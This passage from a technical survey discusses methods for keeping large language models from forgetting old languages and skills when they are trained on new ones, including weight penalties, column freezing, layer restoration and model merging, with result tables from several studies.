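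They trained with six values of $\lambda$, from 0 to $10^{12}$, and ran seven tests in English and Lithuanian. Such large values can make sense because $\lambda$ multiplies squared gradients, which are often tiny. Han and colleagues measured typical gradients of about $10^{-5}$ in the body of a Pythia model, which gives a square of about $10^{-10}$.

Without the penalty, average accuracy fell sharply, and even in Lithuanian it was often lower than the original model's. The model also lost its ability to solve school maths problems. With a suitable penalty, it kept its English performance on all seven tests and improved its Lithuanian scores on five. It kept its maths ability when the penalty strength $\lambda$ was above $10^6$. Its Lithuanian answers started to become less fluent at around $10^9$, and at $10^{12}$ training hardly changed the model.

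The experiment shows that EWC can work without the original data, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 20 to 40 times the rates that Lee et al. and Zhou et al. used to train all of a model's weights on new languages. A lower rate might have prevented much of the damage without any penalty. Šliogeris et al. also didn't try a penalty that treats all weights equally, so it's unclear how much the importance estimates helped. Those estimates came from MMLU, which was also one of the seven tests. English was the only old language tested.

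### Scoring and freezing columns

Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) freezes the important weights completely. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues presented it at the ACL conference in 2026, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. The method has four steps:

1. Run about 500 passages of old-language text through the model. This is the calibration data.
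2. Score every weight as $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$, where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$ and $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over the calibration data.
3. Add up the scores in each column of each matrix, and freeze the highest-scoring half of the columns.
4. Train everything else on the new language, including the input and output embeddings.

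The score comes from Wanda, a method for deciding which weights to delete when shrinking a model. Take a small matrix with two outputs and four inputs:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -2.0 & 0.1 & 1.0 \\ -0.5 & 1.0 & 0.3 & -1.0 \end{bmatrix}$$

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Input norm on English text | 10 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
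| Column score | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Frozen? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Judging by the size of the weights alone would have frozen columns 2 and 4 instead.

Each output is the sum $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so freezing column $j$ fixes how input $j$ contributes to every output. Training the other columns can still change the outputs. Freezing a row leaves one output unchanged, an effect the paper mistakenly attributes to freezing a column.

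Suppose training adds 0.2 to both unfrozen weights in the top row. For an English token with inputs (2, 0.1, 3, 0.5), the first output changes by 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.12. For a Nepali token with inputs (0.1, 2, 0.1, 2), it changes by 0.8. The model can learn Nepali by changing weights whose inputs are weak in English text, and these changes have little effect on English.

### Results in five languages

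Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct on Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, using a separate copy of the model and 200 million tokens of raw text for each language. They compared SSU with full training, AdaLoRA and two methods that also leave half the weights unchanged at each step. Half fine-tuning (HFT) freezes whole matrices chosen at random. Gradient-mask tuning (GMT) skips the half of the weights with the smallest gradients on the new text and reselects them during training.

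The table gives averages over the five languages for the 7B model. Translation scores are chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other columns are percentages.

| Training | Instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | School maths | Safety | Translation into new language | Reading in new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
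| None | 67.5 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 85.1 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| Full | 45.6 | 10.4 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 30.7 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 19.9 | 31.8 |
| HFT | 62.1 | 17.6 | 67.7 | 82.6 | 29.8 | 37.7 |
| GMT | 52.8 | 12.5 | 63.5 | 79.5 | 30.9 | 38.5 |
| SSU, random columns | 60.8 | 18.0 | 68.3 | 83.5 | 30.2 | 39.4 |
| SSU | 66.9 | 27.0 | 75.2 | 85.0 | 31.0 | 40.3 |

Across all the English tests except translation, SSU lowered scores by an average of 3.4% in the 7B model and 2.8% in the 13B model, while full training lowered them by 20.3% and 22.3%. SSU's losses varied between tests, and the 7B model's chat score still fell by 17.1%. In the new languages, SSU matched or slightly beat full training.

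SSU preserved safety almost completely in the 7B model. In the 13B model, the safety score fell from 82.1% to 80.5% with SSU and to 73.7% with full training. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 7B model lost an average of 10.4% of its score with SSU and 49.7% with full training. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the frozen weights support general reasoning as well as English. The HumanEval result could have a simpler explanation if the calibration data included code.

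The other methods scored low on chat partly because their models mixed languages. After training on Igbo, the HFT model answered an English question about caring for a wooden table in a mix of English and Igbo. Across the five languages, a language identifier flagged 16.9% of GMT's replies as mixed, 6.4% of HFT's and 1.0% of SSU's.

Every method used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which weakens the comparison. This rate is low for LoRA methods and probably explains why AdaLoRA learned almost nothing, while full training might have forgotten less at a lower rate. The comparison with freezing random columns is more convincing, because that method froze the same number of weights as SSU and used the same learning rate. It lowered the 7B model's instruction and chat scores by 18.2% on average, compared with 5.9% for SSU.

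SSU's advantage was also smaller on a newer model. When Yamaguchi and colleagues added Igbo to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, full training lowered English scores by only 5.9%, while SSU lowered them by 1.1%. The fully trained model also scored higher on Igbo reading questions, with 38.8% against 35.7% for SSU.

### Why columns work better than single weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo experiment on the 7B model with different choices of what to freeze, always half the weights:

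| Frozen weights | IFEval | AlpacaEval | School maths | Translation into Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.5 | 32.6 | 79.6 | 23.0 |
| Columns, by weight × input norm | 67.0 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 37.1 |
| Columns, by Fisher information | 66.9 | 26.3 | 74.7 | 37.1 |
| Columns, at random | 56.4 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 37.3 |
| Columns, by weight size alone | 49.7 | 8.9 | 63.8 | 36.6 |
| Rows | 54.8 | 11.3 | 67.5 | 36.9 |
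| Single weights | 45.7 | 7.7 | 65.7 | 38.3 |

Fisher information worked as well as the simpler score, so the choice of score matters less than the shape of the frozen group. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the success of freezing columns to preserving complete features, but their explanation depends on the mistaken description of what a frozen column does.

Another possible reason is that changing a weight by $\Delta W_{ij}$ changes the output by $\Delta W_{ij}\,x_j$, regardless of the weight's original size. Freezing the highest-scoring single weights leaves many small weights trainable on inputs that are very active in English, and changing those does just as much damage. Freezing a row protects one output but lets strong English inputs disturb all the unfrozen ones. Freezing a strong input's column keeps its effect on every output from changing. Choosing weights by size alone did worse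 than choosing at random, which could happen if large weights tend to multiply weak inputs, as in the small matrix.

The share of frozen columns controls the trade-off between learning and retention. With Igbo, freezing more columns generally improved English chat and safety but reduced how much the model learned. Scores for Igbo knowledge and for translation from Igbo into English, which needs both languages, dropped sharply once more than 37.5% of the columns were frozen. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend freezing 50% by default, at least 60% if old abilities matter most, and under 40% if the new language matters most.

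SSU always trains the output matrix, using Adam's default epsilon, so it doesn't prevent the drift in rare tokens' rows that Han and colleagues describe. Combining SSU with a higher epsilon might reduce forgetting further, but nobody has tested this.

### What SSU needs from the old languages

Yamaguchi and colleagues calibrated SSU with OLMo 2's original instruction data, which most developers of other models wouldn't have, so they repeated the Igbo experiment with Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. IFEval was 67.3% instead of 67.0%, AlpacaEval was 24.0 instead of 25.0, and no test differed by more. SSU can therefore be calibrated with public data. Using 128 original examples instead of 500 also made little difference. SSU adds little compute, since scoring the weights took about a minute and a half and training took no longer than full training.

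However, English was the only old language tested, so the results don't show whether SSU would protect Spanish, Hindi and Thai in Llama 3.1. Calibrating on English alone would protect only the inputs that are active in English. SSU could be calibrated on all the old languages, but their important columns may not all fit within the frozen half.

The closest test with several old languages comes from speech recognition. Zhang, Mouratidis and Shekhar (2026), in *Preserve to Expand*, trained a small network that connects a frozen speech encoder to a frozen language model. They built one for five Germanic languages, one for five Romance languages and one for five Slavic languages, then trained each on five hours of a new language. To choose the columns, they used five minutes of speech in each old language. They also discarded the smallest weight changes after training. This table gives average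 word error rates for the Germanic and Romance networks, where lower is better:

| Training | Germanic: old | Germanic: new | Romance: old | Romance: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 102.7 | 19.0 | 111.2 |
| Full | 69.7 | 27.9 | 74.5 | 28.1 |
| Full, small changes discarded | 69.1 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 27.8 |
| Random columns frozen, small changes discarded | 29.4 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 29.5 |
| SSU, small changes discarded | 22.8 | 35.8 | 19.6 | 37.4 |

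Discarding small changes barely helped by itself, so freezing columns must have been essential. With SSU, the networks kept nearly all their accuracy in the old languages but learned less of the new one. Protection was weaker for the Slavic network, whose error rate in its old languages rose from 36.9 to 43.6. Protection also depended on keeping the columns frozen to the end. When Zhang and colleagues followed SSU with ordinary training on the new language, the Germanic error rate rose to 67.5. These results are encouraging for protecting multiple languages, but the trained network was small and the language model never changed.

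### Training only the new language's neurons

A developer can also select what to train instead of what to freeze. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the neurons most specific to the new language and trains only those. Across 12 languages, this improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance in the new language more than full training, LoRA or training a random set of neurons did. The model's average score on general tests fell from 63.1 to 63.0.

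This seems to conflict with Yamaguchi and colleagues' view that the new text is a poor guide to which weights should change. But GMT keeps changing which weights it updates, so over a whole run it can change almost any weight, whereas the neuron method fixes a small set in advance. The comparison with full training is doubtful, though, because full training didn't improve performance in the new languages at all, which a badly chosen learning rate could explain.

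### Choosing whole layers

A much simpler rule is to freeze the middle layers, on the theory that they hold abilities shared across languages. LayRA follows this rule with low-rank corrections. In *ELO*, Yoo, Choi and colleagues (2026) detach the first and last layers, train them on the new language without the rest of the model, then put them back and briefly train everything together. They report that this makes training up to 6.46 times faster while preserving English.

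In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) tested which layers cause the losses. They trained Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from five families (Slavic, Germanic, Romance, Indic and Austronesian). Average reading accuracy in those languages fell from 69.9% to 60.2%, even though perplexity improved from 10.2 to 7.2. English accuracy fell from 81.3% to 67.4%, even though English was one of the 32 languages.

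They then restored six neighbouring layers at a time to their original weights, leaving the other layers as trained. ChrF is chrF++ without the word matches. Layers are numbered from 0:

| Layers restored | Reading accuracy (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

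Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered the most reading accuracy, as the theory predicts, but it made translation worse. Translation into English fell by 6.4 points on average, while translation out of English fell by 0.5. The changes in these layers had apparently helped the model translate the other languages into English. Owodunni and Kumar's tests of LayRA would have missed such a loss, because in all of them the model chooses between given answers.

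The best layers to restore also depended on the languages. Restoring layers 5 to 10 raised scores for translation into English by 3.9 points for Romance languages but lowered them by 5.2 points for Indic languages.

### Freezing, penalties and restoration compared

Ahuja and Blevins next trained a separate model for each language family and compared three ways of protecting six layers. They froze the layers, added a penalty on the squared distance from their original weights, or trained normally and restored them afterwards. They protected layers 10 to 15 for the reading test and layers 5 to 10 for translation:

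| Model | Reading accuracy | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| All 32 languages | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| All 32 languages, layers restored | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| One family | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| One family, layers frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |
| One family, penalty | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| One family, layers restored | 71.2 | 45.2 |

The three methods did equally well on reading, and all slightly exceeded the original model. Only restoration helped with translation. Freezing and the penalty lowered the translation average, mostly because the score for Romance languages fell from 54.9 to about 49. Ahuja and Blevins suggest that constraining some layers changes how the other layers learn, whereas restoration keeps what those layers learned during unconstrained training.

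Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, also found that when they trained models on English mathematics, training all the weights and then resetting some worked better than freezing weights from the start. They think training the extra weights makes it easier to find a good solution, even if the final model doesn't need the changes to those weights.

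The table doesn't show that training on many languages at once causes more forgetting than training on one family, because the training settings also differed. The model trained on all 32 languages used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and up to 50,000 steps, while the family models used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and about 17,000. Translation scores also partly measure whether the model produces an answer in the expected format. The Austronesian model returned nothing for 57.5% of the translation requests. Restoring layers 27 to 32 cut that to 7.0% and raised its score from 25.0 to 40.3. In the model trained on all 32 languages, restoring the same layers did the most damage.

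These reading results cover languages in the training text, but Ahuja and Blevins also tested 22 related languages that weren't in it, such as Czech, Swedish and Urdu. Gemma 3's original training data probably included many of them, though its list of languages isn't public. The original model averaged 65.2% on reading and the family models 62.6%. Protecting six layers raised the family models' average to between 63.6% and 63.8%, recovering less than half of the loss. In the Austronesian group, which includes Māori and Malagasy, perplexity rose from 14.0 to 28.4, and freezing layers 10 to 15 only brought it down to 27.7. Each family model was tested only on relatives of its training languages, so the damage to unrelated languages is unknown.

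Weights can also be frozen by type rather than by layer. Han and colleagues froze all the attention weights, which move information between tokens, while training three models on a Korean instruction dataset. This reduced forgetting by 15.5% to 42.7%, with almost no loss of learning. Freezing the feed-forward weights instead reduced forgetting by 8.2% to 47.8%, but the models learned 16.3% to 26.3% less. Nobody has tested whether freezing attention works as well for continued pretraining on raw text.

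No fixed set of layers is safe to copy from one project to another, since the best choice varied with the task, the languages and even the training run. After one ordinary training run, the developer can compare choices by restoring different groups of layers and rerunning the tests, without training again. This needs test material in the old languages, and some of it should be kept aside for the final check, because the group that scores best in the search will look better than it really is.

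## Merging models after training

Model merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, with no further training. Restoring six layers to their original weights is a crude version. After training a model on a new language, a developer can also average the whole model with the original to recover old abilities. Merging can also give an adapted base model the ability to follow instructions, even if no instruction data exists in the new language. Both uses need old text only for testing.

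### The two formulas

Let $\theta_0$ be the original base model, $\theta_L$ the same model after training on the new language, and $\theta_I$ the instruct model that the original developer made from $\theta_0$. Averaging the adapted model with the original gives

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_L = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_L - \theta_0)$$

The difference $\theta_L - \theta_0$ is a task vector, here the change that language training made to the weights, and $\alpha$ is the share of that change the developer keeps. Instruction transfer adds a second task vector, the change that instruction training made:

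$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \beta\,(\theta_L - \theta_0) + \gamma\,(\theta_I - \theta_0)$$

If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, this amounts to adding the instruction change to the adapted model. Here are both formulas applied to three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| After Swahili training | 1.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
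| Instruct model | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average of base and Swahili ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 1.10 | −0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both changes in full ($\beta = \gamma = 1$) | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Language change reduced ($\beta = 0.7$, $\gamma = 1$) | 1.14 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

Weights 1 and 2 merge without interference because only one kind of training changed each of them. Both kinds changed weight 3, but in opposite directions, so the changes cancel out and the merged model gets neither.

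### Why averaging can do better than an even trade

Suppose the original weights minimize the loss on old text, the adapted weights minimize the loss on the new language, and both losses follow a parabola along the line between them. A merged model that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the original weights to the adapted weights then has $\alpha^2$ of the adapted model's forgetting and loses $(1-\alpha)^2$ of its learning. Halfway along, the merged model has 25% of the forgetting and keeps 75% of the learning.

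Real losses don't follow exact parabolas, but the prediction comes close for the Qwen model whose weights Han and colleagues moved partway back. The strongest version undid 81.0% of the forgetting and lost 29.9% of the learning. For that much recovery, the parabolas predict losing 32% of the learning. The mildest version lost 1.0% of the learning and undid 11.4% of the forgetting, less than the 19% predicted for that amount of lost learning.

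### What the models must have in common

The parabolas are only plausible if the two models are close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound on how badly an even average can turn out:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right] \le \frac{C}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

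where $C$ limits how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage.

Models trained from the same checkpoint usually keep fairly similar weights, and their hidden units stay in the same order. That order is arbitrary, because shuffling the units in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change the network's behaviour. If two networks were trained separately, unit 7 in one may have the same function as unit 512 in the other, and averaging the networks mixes unrelated features. The models in a merge therefore need a common ancestor as well as the same shape.

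Merging methods also need matching weight matrices, so an extended vocabulary complicates merging. Models with extra layers are also a problem. Borggren and colleagues found no straightforward way to add an instruction change to such a model, and early attempts gave poor results.

### Branch-and-Merge

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known use of merging to add a language, Branch-and-Merge, which merges repeatedly during training. The method divides the training text into slices and trains two copies of the model, each on a different slice. It then averages the copies and starts the next pair from the result. With eight slices, this takes four rounds.

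One argument for merging is that each copy's change consists of a useful part plus random error. Averaging $K$ copies keeps the useful part and divides the typical error by $\sqrt{K}$, so averaging two copies reduces it by about 29%. The model also ends up closer to its starting weights, because it goes through four successive rounds of training instead of eight.

They added Bulgarian to Llama 3 8B with 82 billion tokens of Bulgarian and 17 billion of substitute replay. Lower is better for the two losses:

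| Training | Bulgarian tests | English tests | Bulgarian loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 63.9 | 1.695 | 2.042 |
| Ordinary | 53.1 | 64.8 | 1.018 | 2.138 |
| Ordinary, half the learning rate | 52.6 | 65.1 | 1.055 | 2.098 |
| Branch-and-Merge | 53.4 | 66.2 | 1.061 | 2.097 |

Branch-and-Merge and halving the learning rate each reduced the rise in English loss by over 40%, and both moved the weights about two-thirds as far as ordinary training did. The two methods had almost identical losses in both languages, but merging scored higher on the tests, by 0.8 points in Bulgarian and 1.2 in English. The lower learning rate reduced Bulgarian test scores by only half a point, though Alexandrov and colleagues describe the lost learning as severe.

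The Llama comparison also tested more than merging, since the slices for Branch-and-Merge alternated between more and less replay. The Mistral 7B comparison is cleaner because it used evenly mixed slices. There, merging raised the English score from 62.0 to 63.7 and left the Bulgarian score unchanged.

The choice of replay text mattered far more. Alexandrov and colleagues compared plain English web text with a broader mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, code and instruction data:

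| Mistral 7B | Bulgarian tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| Web text, ordinary training | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Web text, Branch-and-Merge | 46.2 | 54.5 |
| Mixture, ordinary training | 52.2 | 62.0 |
| Mixture, Branch-and-Merge | 52.1 | 63.7 |

With ordinary training, the better mixture added 8.5 points in Bulgarian and 10.6 in English. Some of that gain probably came from the instruction data, which can teach skills that the tests measure. Merging helped more when the replay text was poor, but the model still scored five points below the original in English.

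The German experiment gave similar results. With web text as replay, Branch-and-Merge scored 54.2 in German and 61.8 in English, compared with 53.5 and 60.8 for ordinary training. The broader mixture, which came with some German instruction data, raised the Branch-and-Merge scores to 57.7 and 65.8. Both experiments tested English as the only old language, so they don't show whether the method preserves others, such as Spanish or Thai. Every version used replay, so the results support Branch-and-Merge as an addition to replay, not a replacement for it.

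### Adding the ability to follow instructions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Llama 2 Chat and the Llama 2 base model. They call this difference the chat vector. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 80 translated questions on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 |
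| Base model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.13 |
| Base model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions, chat vector | 7.37 |
| Chat model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.46 |

Adding the chat vector worked better than fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese instruction examples, and doing both worked better still. Training the chat model on Chinese worked less well than adding the vector at the end, probably because the training damaged the chat model's existing abilities.

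Adding the chat vector also protected the model's English. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2 Chat scored 7.91 on the English questions. The model trained on Chinese text and instructions scored 1.64, and the model trained on Chinese text and then given the chat vector scored 7.04. All these scores come from an automatic grader that treated GPT-4's answers as perfect, and Huang and colleagues didn't check them with human readers.

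The main side effect was that some models answered in English. With the full vector added, a different Chinese model replied in Chinese to only 65.0% of the general questions and 20.9% of the safety questions. Halving the vector almost completely fixed this, but it cut the model's score from 7.07 to 4.61 and raised the share of unsafe answers to prompts involving insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had also been trained on Chinese instructions, half the vector was enough to get good answers in Chinese. A small instruction set in the new language is therefore worth collecting even if the developer plans to merge.

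Huang and colleagues also tried the method on Breeze, a Chinese model built on Mistral 7B with a different vocabulary size. They left out the input and output matrices and added half of Mistral's instruction change to the remaining weights. The merged model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version, so a changed vocabulary doesn't always prevent instruction transfer.

### Mixed results for Swahili, Urdu and Galician

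Owodunni and Kumar scaled down the weight changes from language training instead of those from instruction tuning. They took the changes their LayRA method had made to a base model, multiplied them by 0.7, and added them to the instruct model. They chose 0.7 based on a small experiment, and more elaborate merging methods didn't help in their first trials.

XNLI scores improved in all three new languages. Accuracy on school maths problems rose in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell in Urdu and Galician. English scores stayed high and sometimes exceeded those of the instruct model.

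Owodunni and Kumar suspect that the problems with Urdu come from Llama's poor vocabulary coverage and partly from weight arithmetic itself. Vocabulary coverage can't explain the Galician results, because Galician uses the Latin alphabet. Perhaps the instruct model could already answer many Galician questions by drawing on Spanish and Portuguese, so it had less to gain from the merge and more to lose. Whatever the cause, a developer should compare the merged model with the unmodified instruct model in the new language before assuming that the merge helped.

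### Four Iberian languages

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, ran the largest set of these tests. They trained base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, with 0.3 billion tokens of English as replay. They then merged each one with the matching instruct model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the instruct model's score first and the merged model's second:

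| Language | Multiple-choice tests | Translation into the language (BLEU) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 49.3 / 58.4 | 7.2 / 12.3 | 40.2 / 40.0 |
| Galician | 60.1 / 63.9 | 26.6 / 28.9 | 58.7 / 47.9 |
| Catalan | 61.6 / 64.0 | 30.1 / 32.9 | 52.0 / 47.0 |
| Spanish | 68.2 / 68.9 | 24.0 / 24.5 | 63.8 / 50.1 |

The merged models were more proficient in the languages but mostly followed instructions less well. For Spanish, which Llama already supported, proficiency barely improved and the IFEval score fell by nearly 14 points.

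The merging formula may explain part of that loss. The results in the table come from a weighted average of the adapted model and the instruct model. Valero and colleagues give the adapted model's weight as 1, which by their equation would leave out the instruct model. The software probably rescaled the weights to an even average, which keeps only half of the language change and half of the instruction change ($\beta = \gamma = 0.5$).

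Task arithmetic, which adds weighted changes to a starting model instead of averaging whole models, preserved much more of Qwen 3 8B's instruction following than averaging did. The mean IFEval score across the four languages was 71.3 for the instruct model, 58.2 after averaging and 72.7 after task arithmetic. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the two merging methods scored about the same, at 46.2 and 45.6, both well below the instruct model's 53.7. Valero and colleagues conclude that no merging method is best for every model and language. They found that weights between 0.5 and 1 usually worked, while performance with task arithmetic fell quickly from a weight of about 1.5.

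Averaging protected most other languages. Training the Llama base model on Basque lowered its Spanish score by 2.0 points, but the merged Basque model scored only 0.4 points below the instruct model in Spanish and 1.2 points above it in English. The merged Spanish model was an exception, scoring 40.5 in Basque, down from 49.3.

Multiple-choice tests also missed a complete translation failure in a Llama model merged with Breadcrumbs, a method that discards the smallest and largest weight changes before merging. The model's multiple-choice scores looked normal, at 61.2 in Galician and 63.9 in Catalan, but its translations into those languages scored 0.2 and 0.4 BLEU.

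The merged model also did worse in Basque than a Llama model trained on Basque text and English instructions together, which takes more compute. The merged model scored 58.4 on the Basque tests, 12.3 on translation into Basque and 40.0 on Basque IFEval, compared with 61.8, 15.0 and 46.8 for the jointly trained model. However, the merged model did better on the multiple-choice tests in the other four languages.

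### When the adapted model has moved too far

In the Swedish news study, Borggren and colleagues added the full instruction change to models they had adapted with LoRA and with full training. These are the averages on six newsroom tasks for Ministral 3, a model family from the French company Mistral:

| Model | Full training | Full training + instruction change | LoRA | LoRA + instruction change |
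|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 41.5 | 39.1 | 41.3 | 42.3 |
| 8B | 44.1 | 38.6 | 44.5 | 46.0 |

Instruction transfer helped only the LoRA models. Nearly all of the fully trained 8B model's drop came from one task, sorting articles by topic, where its score fell from 72.4 to 42.3. Its average on the other five tasks fell by only 0.6 points. On a broader set of Swedish tests, though, its score fell from 45.9 to 40.9, while the LoRA model's score barely changed.

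Borggren and colleagues suggest that LoRA works better because it keeps the model closer to the weights on which the original developer trained instruction following. In the 3B models, LoRA moved the weights by 8% of their original size on average, compared with 18% for full training. This fits Song and Zheng's bound, but LoRA isn't required, since Valero and colleagues trained all the weights at a fairly low learning rate and their merges still improved the new languages. Borggren and colleagues tested only one model family and always added the instruction change at full strength, so adding it at lower strength might have worked for the fully trained models. Before merging, a developer can measure how far the weights have moved, but nobody has established a safe limit.

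### Can a repair after training work?

Averaging a specialised model with its original is common, but according to *Model Merging* (2026), researchers have studied it less systematically than other kinds of merging. The published results seem to contradict each other, partly because the experiments edited different weights and measured different things.

Three of the merging papers come from outside language adaptation or do more than average models. *BidirLM* (2026) turned language models into encoders, which read text in both directions, and then averaged them with the originals. *CFA* (2026) took a vision-language model trained to navigate by reinforcement learning and averaged it with the original. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) copied only the parameters most active for a lost ability into the damaged model, then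 trained it briefly so that the copied parameters would work with the rest.

| Study | Weights edited | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Output rows of absent tokens | Loss on English and code | At most 4.6% of forgetting undone |
| Han and colleagues | All, part of the way back | Loss on English and code | 11.4% to 81.0% of forgetting undone |
| Ahuja and Blevins | Layers 10 to 15, all the way back | Reading and translation | Reading up 5.9 points, translation down 3.5 |
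| *BidirLM* | All, part of the way back | Performance as an encoder | Best with about half of each model |
| *CFA* | All, part of the way back | The new navigation task | Over 15 points below the paper's own method |
| Harmon and colleagues | All, part of the way back | Single questions, right or wrong | No reliable benefit |
| Jin and colleagues | Under 5% of channels in most cases, then training | Multilingual maths and science | Lost abilities recovered |

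Han and colleagues' two results are compatible, because moving every weight back toward its original value by the same proportion reduces both the drift in the output rows and the changes that compensate for it. Resetting a small part of the model can still work, as the restored layers show, if the developer finds the right part. Jin and colleagues avoided the problem with extra training, so their method doesn't rely on arithmetic alone.

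The navigation result shows that averaging lost much of the new skill, which doesn't contradict findings that averaging restores old skills.

Harmon and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain away. They averaged the weights of three specialised 7-billion-parameter models, each with the checkpoint it was trained from. Mixing in even a small share of the original weights made Qwen 2.5 Coder worse and severely damaged the reasoning model OpenThinker3, though an earlier OpenThinker improved slightly. They measured losses relative to the specialised model, so some of the damage was to new skills, but Coder also regained few of the answers it had lost during specialisation. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far from the originals for averaging to work. Distance can't be the whole explanation, though, because averaging worked in *BidirLM* even for a Gemma model whose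 weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.78 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction).

A model can therefore be repaired after training, but this usually undoes some of the new learning and can fail completely. There is little direct evidence for new languages. Han and colleagues' whole-model result is based on one small model and on loss alone. No study in the table compares averaging with training at a lower learning rate, which matched Branch-and-Merge on loss in the Bulgarian experiment.

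Averaging the original and language-trained weights takes little effort, since the developer already has both. A reasonable test is to keep 90%, 70% and 50% of the weight change from language training, then plot learning of the new language against retention of earlier abilities for each version and for a run at a lower learning rate. If the averaged models don't offer a better trade-off than the lower-rate run, lowering the learning rate is the simpler choice.

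## Adding languages one after another

A developer who adds Galician this year may want to add Swahili next year. Training on Swahili can then damage the model's performance in Galician as well as in the original languages. If each addition lowers accuracy in the earlier languages by two points and the losses add up, the original languages lose ten points after five additions. The developer can protect Galician more easily than an original language such as Spanish, though, because they still have the Galician training text and can replay it.

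There are three main procedures:

- **Joint training:** train the released model on both languages at once.
- **Training in series:** train on Galician, then train the resulting model on Swahili.
- **Merging:** train a separate copy of the released model on each language, then average the copies.

If the Swahili text arrives late, the developer can still train jointly by restarting from the released weights and using all the text collected so far, but this takes more compute. With 1.2 billion tokens per language, adding five languages one after another takes 6 billion tokens of training. Restarting for each new language takes 1.2 + 2.4 + 3.6 + 4.8 + 6.0 = 18 billion.

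### Galician and Swahili in both orders

Owodunni and Kumar compared the three procedures on Llama 3.1 8B, using LayRA, their method of training low-rank corrections in selected layers. In series, they keep only part of the change from the second stage:

$$\theta_{\text{series}} = \theta_1 + \lambda'\,(\phi_2 - \theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the model after training on the first language, and $\phi_2$ is the same model after further training on the second. The equation printed in their paper subtracts a model trained only on the second language instead of $\theta_1$. This is almost certainly a mistake, because training on one language after another never produces such a model. The formula should also return $\phi_2$ when $\lambda' = 1$, and it does so only if it subtracts $\theta_1$.

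They set $\lambda'$ to 0.5 and gave the two copies equal weight when merging. The rows for old languages average the supported languages in each test:

| Test and language | Original | Joint | Galician, then Swahili | Swahili, then Galician | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Swahili | 39.2 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| XNLI, Galician | 47.6 | 56.1 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| XNLI, old | 50.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
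| PAWS-X, Swahili | 61.0 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
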